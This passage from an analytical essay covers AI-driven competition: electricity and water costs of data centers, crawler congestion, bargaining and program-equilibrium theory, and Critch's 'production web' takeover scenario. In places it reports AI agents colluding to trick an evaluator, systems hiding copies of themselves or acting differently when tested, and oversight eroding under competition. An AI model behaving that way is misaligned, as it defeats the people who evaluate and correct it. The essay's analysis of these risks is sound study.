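Causes other than data centers explain much of the rise in electricity bills. Average residential prices rose by about 20 percent between 2021 and 2024, according to Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026). Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates* cites extreme weather and utilities' spending on aging equipment.

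National averages can hide increases near new data centers. *Don't Blame the Data Centers* describes research by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt on points on the grid that get their first data center. Over the next year, the part of the wholesale price that reflects crowded power lines rises there by $2.30 per megawatt-hour, or about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech paper that found a small average increase in retail rates in some counties after data centers arrived.

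### A grid with little to spare

The clearest exception is PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to set what it pays power plant owners to be available in a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, and has stayed above $320 in the three auctions since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's government.

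PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in customer charges from the last four auctions to data centers, Utility Dive reports. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive.

Much of this money is a transfer to the owners of existing plants. It would do more good if it led to new plants, but the New Jersey investigation found that obstacles outside the market slow construction. Investors also hesitate because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

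Meanwhile, PJM's safety margin is shrinking. PJM uses auctions to secure more capacity than customers are likely to need, so that a heat wave or a broken plant doesn't cause blackouts. The auctions fell short of its target by about 210 megawatts for the year starting in June 2026 and about 6,520 megawatts for the following year, Utility Dive reports. This is closer to depletion than a price rise is, because each new data center reduces the margin that protects every customer, while its owner bears only part of the added risk. Unlike a collapsed fish stock, the margin recovers as soon as enough new plants open or demand falls.

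Texas may face similar pressure. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of building all 371 data center projects that companies have announced there, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour during the hot half of the year, or $16.40 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for power lines.

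Companies probably won't build every project, but much of the increase would come from the first ones. If they build only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if they build everything.

The amount of electricity demand that goes unmet depends heavily on where data centers are built. If Texas added no new power plants or power lines, 5 gigawatts of data centers in Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over the season. The same data centers in Childress, in the northwest of the state, would leave more than 500 times as much, because the lines there can't carry enough power.

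Poor planning in this model would waste real resources as well as raise prices. If developers can build gas plants only at existing sites, meeting the demand with plants and batteries alone requires $16.7 billion of investment a year. Building transmission lines as well cuts that to $4.5 billion. Allowing gas plants next to the data centers saves about as much and reduces the price increase for households to 0.92 cents. If data centers don't help pay for the transmission network, households pay 1.87 cents more instead of 1.64, but that difference only shifts costs from data centers to households.

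### Chips, turbines and places in line

AI companies have also bought up much of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that AI chips need. The IEA expects the shortage to last at least through the end of 2027. If manufacturers switch production from ordinary memory to this kind, people who buy laptops and phones will pay more too. This is ordinary scarcity, in which the buyers who value the chips most get them, and high prices earn manufacturers more and encourage them to build factories. The same is true of gas turbines, whose orders rose by 70 percent in 2025.

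A place in line for a grid connection can be more like a commons. If a request costs little, a developer that hasn't decided where to build has a reason to file several. The IEA notes that data centers often request larger connections than they need at first because their owners install the computers gradually. As with the AI assistants that reserve a table at every restaurant in town, each developer gains some flexibility while others wait longer. Grid operators then have to guess which projects are real, and customers may end up paying for plants and lines that nobody needs.

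A deposit that developers lose if they don't build would discourage these requests. Memory chips have less of this problem, because a company that orders chips it doesn't need has to pay for them.

### Air and water

Carbon dioxide is a clearer case of depletion, because the atmosphere is a shared sink and data center owners usually don't pay for the full damage from their electricity's emissions. The IEA expects data centers' emissions to rise by 70 percent by 2030, according to Kitson. Their electricity use would double, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15 percent. Natural gas would supply around 60 percent of data centers' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewable sources about 70 percent in the European Union.

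The amounts are still a small share of the total. The IEA's April projections put data center emissions at about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 percent of emissions from the world's electricity. AI could also help others save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules by 2035 if companies adopt them widely. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than three times what data centers would use in 2030. These savings don't give a data center's owner any reason to choose cleaner power, however.

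Competition probably makes the electricity dirtier. Grid connections are slow, so some American developers are building their own gas plants. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* counts more than 100 gigawatts of gas plants planned for data center sites worldwide, though in its summary the IEA expects only about 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. People who live near such a plant breathe its exhaust whether or not they use AI.

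Water depletion is harder to judge from national or global totals, because an aquifer in one valley can run dry while the next valley has plenty. Suppose rain returns 100 million liters a year to an aquifer, and farms and homes take 90 million. A data center that evaporates another 20 million for cooling would shrink the stock by 10 million a year. If the data center instead bought a farm's right to pump 20 million liters, and the farm stopped pumping that water, total use would stay at 90 million and the stock would not shrink. The stock also would not shrink if the data center added its 20 million to existing use but rain returned 200 million liters a year.

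To show that data centers are depleting a water source, a study would have to measure local withdrawals, how fast the source refills, and how other users respond. The type of cooling inside the building isn't enough to show it. Densely packed AI computers increasingly need liquid cooling, but the liquid may circulate in a closed loop, and water use depends on how the building releases the heat outdoors.

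### Crawlers and puzzles on the open web

Rivalry between AI companies can harm small websites more directly. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing to download training data brought down some small code-hosting sites. The crawlers' operators didn't intend this, but they sent so many requests that the traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately floods a site with traffic. Their one sentence about a few sites doesn't establish how common or costly the problem is. Site operators' logs and bills would be the best evidence, because they can show how much traffic crawlers add to that from readers.

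Suppose a site can send 100 pages a second and its readers request 10. Four crawlers that each request 20 pages a second bring the total to 90, which the site can handle. A fifth brings it to 110, and pages start failing for everyone. Each AI company gets the pages it downloads, while the site's owner pays for the server. A company that slows its own crawler may gain nothing, because another company's crawler can use the freed capacity.

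In Ostrom's terms this is congestion, since the server works normally again once the crawlers leave. It could lead to lasting losses if owners respond by closing their sites or putting pages behind a login, leaving fewer freely available pages for both readers and AI companies.

Some site owners instead make the visitor's browser solve a much easier version of the Bitcoin miners' puzzle before the site sends a page. The browser guesses until it finds a code that starts with enough zeros. If each digit of the code has 16 possible values, four zeros take 65,536 guesses on average, and each additional zero multiplies that number by 16. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

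Suppose a puzzle takes one second of processor time. A reader who opens one page barely notices, but a crawler that needs a new solution for each of a million pages uses about 278 hours. At 3 cents an hour, that costs about $8, which an AI company that wants the pages can easily pay. These puzzles therefore work best against crawlers that can't run the puzzle's code or whose operators don't think the site is worth the effort.

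Making the puzzle 100 times as hard would raise the crawler's bill to about $830 but make each reader wait 100 seconds, or longer on an old phone. The site can let a browser that has solved one puzzle skip further puzzles for a week, but then crawlers may reuse their solutions too.

Both sides use electricity on these puzzles without improving the pages. Some of this spending is like Posner's cost of guarding against thieves, and may be worthwhile if the site would otherwise go down. But a fee would waste less. If the crawler paid the site $8 instead of spending $8 on puzzles, it would have the same reason to request fewer pages, and the owner could use the money to run the server. However, the site can collect a fee only if it knows who sent the crawler, so anonymous crawlers can avoid paying.

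Sharing would save even more. If 20 companies each download the same million pages, the site answers 20 million requests, but it would answer almost none if it published the pages as one file hosted elsewhere for all of them to copy. But a company that hopes to have better data than its rivals may still crawl the site for the newest pages.

AI systems may soon make more of these decisions. Willis and colleagues describe a service with limited capacity shared by many AI assistants, each working for a different user. If an assistant sends requests as fast as it can, its user gets answers sooner, but when most assistants do this, everyone waits longer. The assistants act too quickly for people to approve each request, so users can only set a general policy in advance. The assistants would still be competing on behalf of their users, not for goals of their own.

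### How much of the investment is a race

The largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75 percent in 2026, which would bring it above $700 billion. Five of these companies together now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Some of this spending goes to projects that have little to do with AI.

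If everyone in the tug-of-war pulled half as hard, the rope would stay where it was and nobody would lose anything. If every AI developer halved its spending at the same time, the ranking might also stay the same, but customers would have less computing power and would probably wait longer for better models, so not all of the spending is contest waste. The IEA reports that major AI providers' active users tripled in a year and their revenue grew fivefold. That growth can't come only from taking each other's customers, so a good part of the spending must be producing something people want.

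Some of the spending may be wasted even though revenue is rising, because developers that train equally good models partly duplicate each other's work, like laboratories racing to develop the same drug. The extra spending may still be worthwhile, because competition lowers prices and gives customers an alternative if one service fails. That depends on how much more people use AI at the lower price, which the companies' total spending doesn't measure.

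Spending on speed is easier to identify. The IEA calculates that a data center that generates its own power from gas needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand to run reliably. A company with no rivals might sometimes avoid this cost by waiting for a grid connection. Waiting would also save electricity, since a task might take a tenth as much energy next year as it does this year.

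But customers can benefit from an earlier opening. Suppose a company pays an extra $300 million to open a data center a year early and earns $400 million from its customers that year. If those customers would otherwise have had no service, opening early was probably worth the extra money. If they would have gotten the same service from a rival at the same price, the company has mostly spent $300 million to take the rival's business.

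Researchers could also look at what companies do when a rival suffers a setback unrelated to demand, such as a town's refusal to approve a data center. If the others build faster, they are probably serving customers whom the rival can't. If they slow down because they no longer fear falling behind, part of their earlier spending was meant to protect their position relative to the rival. Companies' responses to a rival's larger budget are less informative, because the budget might be a sign that the rival expects more customers.

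How companies use the equipment later would provide more evidence. Chips that serve paying customers for years have produced more than a temporary lead. If companies retire working chips that customers could still use soon after a rival releases a better model, more of the spending was probably part of a race. Government spending needs a similar test of whether it produces more than a lead. The IEA describes one race to build more powerful models and another, on which China is particularly focused, to apply AI across the economy. A factory that AI makes more efficient remains more efficient even if every other country's factories improve just as much.

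## Whether capable optimizers would bargain the waste away

Rivals can gain by agreeing to avoid waste and share what they save. In Wei Dai's example, each of the two players would have finished with a third more if they had agreed to split the unclaimed galaxy instead of burning resources to compete for it. Players able to travel between galaxies could presumably work this out, so perhaps capable optimizers would make a deal before they wasted much.

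The argument needs four premises:

1. When rivals waste resources, some agreement would leave all of them better off.
2. Capable rivals can find such an agreement.
3. They can make it binding.
4. They can settle how to divide the gains without wasting them in the process.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's farm and destroy crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so if crops sell for $1 a ton, the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will add that steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to add it, and the rancher gives up that money if he does. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so the law affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

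This works only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase calls very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write a contract and check that the others keep to it, and the expense often prevents a deal. AI systems could make much of this cheaper, since an assistant could negotiate with thousands of others at once. But finding the right parties may get harder if one system can appear under any number of names.

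In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational states ever fight. Suppose two states can agree to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole $100. Each state would then get $30 on average from fighting ($50 minus the $20 cost), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon complains that most explanations of war leave out what stops states from agreeing to such a split. The security dilemma, for example, explains why states arm and distrust each other, but not why they don't negotiate.

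Repeated dealings also give rivals a reason to keep their word, as they do for the fishers in Cave's model.

Fearon argues that rational states might still fight because they hide information from each other or can't commit to keeping a deal. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, less convincing. AI systems might handle each of these problems better or worse than states do.

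### Hidden strength

If both states are sure of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fully rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so one of them must know something the other doesn't. Telling each other what they know may not help, because each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

A side can also weaken itself by revealing the truth. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing that its forces were good, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

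In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These cryptographic methods prove a statement without revealing anything else. A country might use one to prove that enough of its missiles would survive an attack, without revealing their locations. But the proof would rely on data about the missiles, and somebody would still have to check that the data are accurate.

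AI may also give rivals more to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellite images can reveal an army's equipment and help estimate a data center's capacity, but can't show which algorithms it runs. A system could also hide copies of itself, and an honest system would struggle to prove that it had none. More openness doesn't always ease tensions, since a country might learn that its rival is further ahead than it feared.

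### Programs that read each other

AI systems could show each other the code that determines how they will act. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma from the arms race, in which each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player now submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses for the player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

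One such program, called CliqueBot, holds back if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 4. A player who switches to another program faces an armed rival and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. Restraint is therefore stable even if they play only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this idea to work from the 1980s.

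CliqueBot is fragile, because two versions that differ by a single comma will arm against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes more flexible programs, such as FairBot, which holds back if it can prove that the other program will. A theorem in logic implies that two FairBots hold back against each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend circularly on the other's.

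Another version uses simulation instead of proofs. It holds back immediately with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on for about 20 layers on average, until one layer holds back immediately and every layer above it does the same.

Reading each other's code makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that if both players submit programs that always arm, neither can gain by switching, however much the programs can see. They also prove what happens when two kinds of cautious program meet, one that arms unless it can prove that the other will hold back, and one that holds back unless it can prove that the other will arm. The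 first arms, while the second, more trusting program holds back and gets 0.

The researchers found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in their experiments. But they also prove that if each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players arm.

Real AI systems may be closer to that case. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. A rival can test a system instead, but if the system recognizes the test, it may behave differently afterward. The rival also needs to know that the code it inspected is the code that will run.

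Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that uncooperative AI systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative even if they saw only a small chance that their peers were doing the same. For example, if a program that always arms turns itself into FairBot, it still gets 2 against a rival that always arms, but it gets 4 instead of 2 against a rival that has also become FairBot. With a 1 percent chance of meeting such a rival, it gains 0.02 on average.

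This is a good argument when a system loses little by changing and rivals can verify the change. But a system that shows a rival how it works might expose itself to attack, and it could easily lose more than 0.02 that way. The change also lowers its payoff against a rival that always holds back, since a program that arms gets 5 against that rival and FairBot gets only 4.

### Promises that a stronger party can break

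Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. The threat of retaliation that restrains fishers doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate.

The same can happen to the states dividing $100 if striking first brings a large advantage. If whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, each can expect $40 from a surprise attack, so both would still prefer an even split. If the attacker wins 75 percent of the time, each can expect $55. Satisfying both would then take $110, but there is only $100. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever caused a war by itself, even in 1914, but argues that even a smaller advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes more dangerous.

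A shift in power can also make a promise worthless. Suppose two rivals can share $100 a year for ten years, or fight now at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning all $1,000. Sharing equally would give each $500, while fighting would give each $480 on average. But from next year, one rival will be certain to win any war. That rival can promise to keep sharing, but nothing will make it do so. The most it can reliably offer the other is this year's $100, so the other attacks now.

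*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain an advantage that no coalition could overcome. No one could then force it to keep its earlier promises. Its rivals might therefore attack before it developed superintelligence, even though everyone would prefer a deal that shared the benefits.

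The post suggests building a system that would refuse to help its own country dominate others. That could work better than a treaty, because the system that gave the country its power would also limit how the country could use it. But rivals would have to verify that the system would refuse, and that its owners couldn't retrain it.

Even a binding agreement may not cover everyone who could use the resource. If boat owners in an open-access fishery agreed to run fewer boats, the returning profit would attract new owners who weren't part of the agreement. AI systems that can copy themselves could add newcomers much faster than shipyards can add boats.

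### Prizes that can't be divided

If the $100 prize can't be split, the two states could toss a coin for it. The toss would be worth $50 to each, compared with $30 from fighting. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to assign construction contracts. States can also pay each other or trade one issue for another, which is why Fearon thinks indivisible prizes rarely explain a war.

After the toss, the loser gets nothing if it accepts the result, but fighting is still worth $30, so it fights. Powell (2006) therefore argues that the problem with indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. AI systems would do better here if they could hand the prize to a program that neither controlled and that would follow the result of the toss.

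### Merging instead of trading

Two rivals might avoid many of these problems by merging. Coase noted that a company replaces bargaining with management. If one person owns both the ranch and the farm, nobody has to negotiate about the third steer. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, points out that companies that merge spend less on bargaining and enforcing contracts but still have to deal with managers and employees who pursue their own interests. AI systems might avoid that problem by building a successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals.

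The two systems could agree on a design for the successor, build it where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. Neither would have to trust the other's account of its intentions. But either could hide a copy of itself or hold back some of its resources. The two systems would also need to specify their goals precisely enough to combine them, which may be difficult if those goals are spread across a neural network.

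Wei Dai has argued that an AI system that lets people shut it down or change it couldn't easily merge with one that doesn't. The safest systems might then miss out on the best deals, and their owners would have to choose between giving up control and competing at a disadvantage.

Wei Dai also noted, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), that two rational systems might be willing to merge only into a successor that is irrational by the standards of decision theory. Suppose they both want the same indivisible prize for different purposes and would accept a successor that tosses a coin to choose between them. The two founders would insist on the toss, but in standard theory no agent prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. A successor that valued one purpose more would choose it, and one that valued them equally could skip the toss.

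### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments can itself cause a disaster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Suppose two of them must divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one irrevocably commits to taking $80, the other does best to accept $20, so each wants to commit first. If both commit to $80 before learning what the other has done, neither gets anything.

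Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help. An agent that thinks longer may make a better commitment, but it may also discover that its rival has already made one. Speed adds to the pressure to commit first, because a system that can commit within a millisecond leaves its rival almost no time to negotiate.

Agents can discourage greedy demands without always refusing them. If one agent thinks $50 is a fair share for the other, and the other demands $60, the first can accept 80 percent of the time. Demanding $60 then yields only $48 on average, less than asking for $50. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would lose some deals this way, but most would go through. This doesn't help if the other agent has already bound itself to refuse anything less than $80.

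Another proposal is a mandatory delay in which agents can see one another's commitments and withdraw their own, though they might then race to exploit the rules of the delay. Some people have been confident about a solution, as the title *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* shows. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating to disaster.

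Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that aligning AI systems doesn't sufficiently reduce the risk of bargaining failure between them, and that people can't safely leave the problem to the systems. In Torges's view, developers are in a better position to coordinate than their more far-sighted successors. That conflicts with Kosoy's suggestion that people could delegate the design of cooperative AI to aligned but uncooperative systems. Commitment races support Torges's view, because an early system could make a bad commitment that binds its wiser successor. Kosoy's argument is stronger for problems that rivals can put off until they have better tools.

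### Deals that favor the reckless

Suppose bargaining works perfectly and nothing burns. Wei Dai argues that the deal would still favor whoever could credibly threaten destruction.

Two parties share a world worth 100. If they fail to agree, one of them will destroy it. The reckless party values a destroyed world at 0. The cautious party cares about everyone who would die, so it values that outcome at −50. An agreement therefore creates a total gain of 150, and if they divide it equally, each gains 75. The reckless party ends up with 75 and the cautious one with 25. The agreement prevents the destruction, but the cautious party gets a smaller share because it cares about the deaths.

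This is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one. They would gain about as much influence and could decide later what to do with it. If people controlled 99 percent of the world's resources and unaligned AI controlled 1 percent, the people could form 99 groups that each did as well as the AI. Together, these groups should expect to keep about 99 percent of the influence.

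People who want the world to survive can copy strategies such as investing or building factories, but they can't convincingly copy a threat to destroy it. Wei Dai adds that the theoretical case for strategy stealing requires a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, no player can threaten to make everyone worse off. Christiano lists this kind of threat among eleven ways the assumption could fail, but has no firm view of how serious it is.

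The cautious party could refuse to give in to threats. If the reckless party knew this for certain, it would have no reason to make any. But refusing is dangerous if the party making the threat doesn't mind carrying it out. It can also be hard to tell a threat from ordinary hard bargaining.

Threats also bring back some of the waste. Coase noticed that a rancher might enlarge his herd just so the farmer would pay him more to reduce it. He treated this as a preliminary that wouldn't affect the final size of the herd, but preliminaries can use up resources themselves. For example, the rivals that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe build weapons only to bargain with them. To avoid that waste, rivals have to agree to limit weapons before they build them.

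### Institutions that end the competition

Assadi asks how humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future," in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were sicker and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people on the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought.

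Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. If each had a 50 percent chance of holding given that the ones before it failed, there would be a 12.5 percent chance that none held. Assadi doesn't endorse a particular estimate, but argues that dismissing the danger requires high confidence in at least one of the three.

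A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage. AI might make such a government easier to sustain, because an AI that enforces laws needn't age or die, and people could reset it if its goals drifted. But a government strong enough to end all competition could also do great harm, and it would have to last. Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, it would have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

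Coordination without a government has worked in the villages Ostrom studied and, on a larger scale, in the campaign to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. The parties must be able to make and keep the kinds of deals that Fearon's obstacles prevent.

If defense is much easier than attack, a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes. This would protect its land and buildings, but rivals could still deplete a shared sea or pollute the air without invading.

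Secure property rights can prevent a race. If an authority had assigned half of Wei Dai's unclaimed galaxy to each player, neither would have had to burn anything. Coase also pointed out that people can't trade rights until someone has defined them. The players might still compete over who got which rights, as companies do when a city gives away a taxi monopoly, so the method of assigning them matters. Any such system also needs an enforcer, unless owners can defend their property well enough without one.

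### People outside the deal

A bargain protects the parties to it. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The rules reduced the risk that those governments would fight each other over it, but no African ruler took part in the conference.

AI systems can cooperate at outsiders' expense too. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, including some that ended their own runs to get information for the others. The researchers study transparency partly because it could help AI systems collude when people want them to check each other's work.

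Ending the waste can even leave outsiders worse off. If the same two rivals disarmed, they would produce twice as many goods. Suppose making goods takes water from a river and making arms takes none. The rivals would then use twice as much water, leaving less for the villagers downstream.

In Coase's example, the farmer can keep the rancher's third steer off his land if the law entitles him to compensation or he can afford to pay the rancher. Otherwise he loses his crops, even if the rancher bargains perfectly with everyone else. People would be in a similar position among AI systems that bargained with each other instead of fighting. To protect themselves, people would need enforced rights, something to trade that the systems wanted, or a party to the bargain that cared about them.

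## Whether the losses would reach what humans need to live

If competing AI systems used up enough land, water and air, people left out of their bargains might not only lose income but be unable to survive. The best-known version of this argument is a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines management software so effective that it replaces many managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate so quickly that they increasingly trade with each other. Their network grows to include builders, utilities, materials suppliers and robot-run factories, until it can make almost anything without help from the rest of the economy. Critch calls this network the production web.

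People benefit at first, because goods become very cheap and the companies pay generous severance to the workers they replace. Each company roughly aims to maximize production, but its exact aims are encoded in software that nobody can interpret. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Antitrust lawsuits fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, and prices keep falling. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. Eventually the companies no longer need to please people, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

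Critch tells the story in several ways, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on which company or AI system takes each step. Fixing or closing one company wouldn't help much, because others would take its place.

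In the fastest version, each factory builds five more every day. If each covered a square kilometer, the descendants of a single factory would fill all the land on Earth in 11 days, so they would run short of materials and energy much sooner. The three AI organizations that own these factories avoid a conflict by dividing the planet into three sectors, but this agreement does nothing to help the people who live there.

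The argument behind the story rests on five premises.

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| AI systems run most production | People keep control of important industries |
| The systems compete without binding limits | Governments, or the systems themselves, agree on limits |
| Some things people need have no price and are useless to machines | Somebody owns them or charges for damaging them |
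| Sparing those things costs a competitive edge | The cost is too small to affect who wins |
| People can't enforce limits | The damage shows while people can still close factories |

Machines can destroy something they have no use for, just as a mill's waste can kill fish that the mill's owner doesn't eat. People could lose oxygen and a stable climate this way. They would be more likely to lose farmland and fresh water by being outbid, because these usually have owners or prices, and machines can use land for solar panels and water for cooling.

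The story may also exaggerate the pressure on companies. One reviewer of Critch's post objected that it assumes much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object to changes. But competition could also make limits harder to enforce. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of companies using AI to find better pesticides, where the most profitable pesticides might be those whose harm is hardest to trace.

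### Would aligned systems let it happen?

In the discussion of Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked why the companies would end up with this goal. If each AI system did what its company's shareholders wanted, the company would still produce a lot, but it would use the proceeds to benefit the shareholders. Shareholders need food and oxygen, so if either ran short, their AI systems should work as hard to secure it as they do to build factories. An AI chief executive that foresaw the danger would also explain it to the board.

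Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can gradually reduce it. An AI chief executive might at first meet the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to check in less often. The AI warns that its decisions will get worse from the board's point of view, and the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on oversight, but none is willing to fall behind by stopping alone. Even rare errors add up over many decisions. A system that makes an acceptable decision 99.99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of making 10,000 acceptable decisions in a row.

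Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board really wants. If so, the story shows that competition could lead people to use systems that aren't aligned well enough, not that aligned systems would ruin the planet by competing.

They also disagreed about how much restraint costs. Companies that reinvest more grow faster, but Christiano argued that owners who spend a little on human needs would fall behind very slowly. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 percent of their income and one reinvests 95 percent. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, that owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

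10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) = 0.69.

The owner has lost less than a third of its share. Christiano roughly estimated a half, so the calculation slightly strengthens the point.

Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but argued that ignoring them could bring a real advantage early on. In his example, two societies both want to preserve human values, but a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence in one of them, and that society pulls ahead. Each step is too small to alarm anyone, and by the time the society's leaders notice, they can't easily restrain the group. The other society copies the first to keep up.

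Critch didn't quantify this early advantage, which depends on how companies compete. If restraint makes a company grow 0.99 percent whenever its rivals grow 1 percent, it ends up only 4 percent smaller than them after they have grown 64-fold. But if customers always buy from the cheapest seller, a company whose costs are 1 percent higher could lose all its business within a year.

Carl Shulman, who has estimated that preserving human values would require giving up very little even over cosmic time, doubted that governments would let competing AI systems drive humans extinct. A few large powers control much of the world's economy and even more of its AI and computing industries. They already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. Truthful AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else.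 These governments are also few enough to bargain with each other. Shulman added that this could change if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers.

Critch gave at least a 10 percent chance that this century two or more societies would race to give up control over their technology until people died out. Critch put the chance that a single AI system or group would take over the world at no more than about 3 percent.

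Critch's account is most convincing in the early stages, when a board gives up a little oversight and gets an immediate benefit. It is weaker near the end, because no board that expects its members to starve has much reason to care about market share. For the story to end in extinction, people have to lose the ability to stop the companies before the danger becomes obvious to them.

### What competition adds

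A sole owner of a fishery leaves more fish in the water than fishers with open access do, because the owner's future income depends on the stock. In the Gordon–Schaefer example, the owner kept a stock of 60 and open access left 20. But the owner has this incentive to protect only what it needs. A single AI that ran every factory and was indifferent to people would protect its supplies of copper and cooling water. If cleaning the air used any of its resources, it would let the air become unbreathable.

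Replacing ten indifferent rivals with one indifferent AI therefore wouldn't save anybody. A monopoly that sells to people usually produces less than competing companies would, to keep its prices high, so it would also pollute less. But an AI that used its output for its own projects wouldn't have that reason to limit production.

Competition makes more difference if the AI systems care about people a little. Suppose one AI runs all production and would have to give up 10 to spare people. If it values their survival at 20, it spares them. Now suppose ten AI systems each run a tenth of production and each value people's survival at 20. A system that holds back loses 1 directly and removes a tenth of the danger, which is worth 2 to it, so it would still hold back. But if rivals also take business worth 5 from any system that holds back, it loses 6 and gains only 2. None of the ten then holds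 back, even though each would gain 20 and lose only 1 if they all did, since no system would lose business to the others.

The number of AI systems can also affect the chance that people are spared. Suppose each system independently has an 80 percent chance of caring enough about people to spare them. If any one system can ruin the environment alone, a single system is much safer than ten, because the chance that all ten care is only 11 percent. If any one system can instead protect people from the rest, ten are safer, because the chance that none of them cares is about one in 10 million. Systems with similar designs and training would probably be alike in whether they care, which would make both differences smaller.

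Critch thinks factories are more likely to cover the Earth if many AI systems compete than if one is in charge, because competition selects for systems that produce quickly. Faster production also leaves people less time to respond. If a society needs ten years to notice a danger and pass a law, it can deal with damage that builds up over fifty years but not damage that builds up over five.

### Heat, land, water and oxygen

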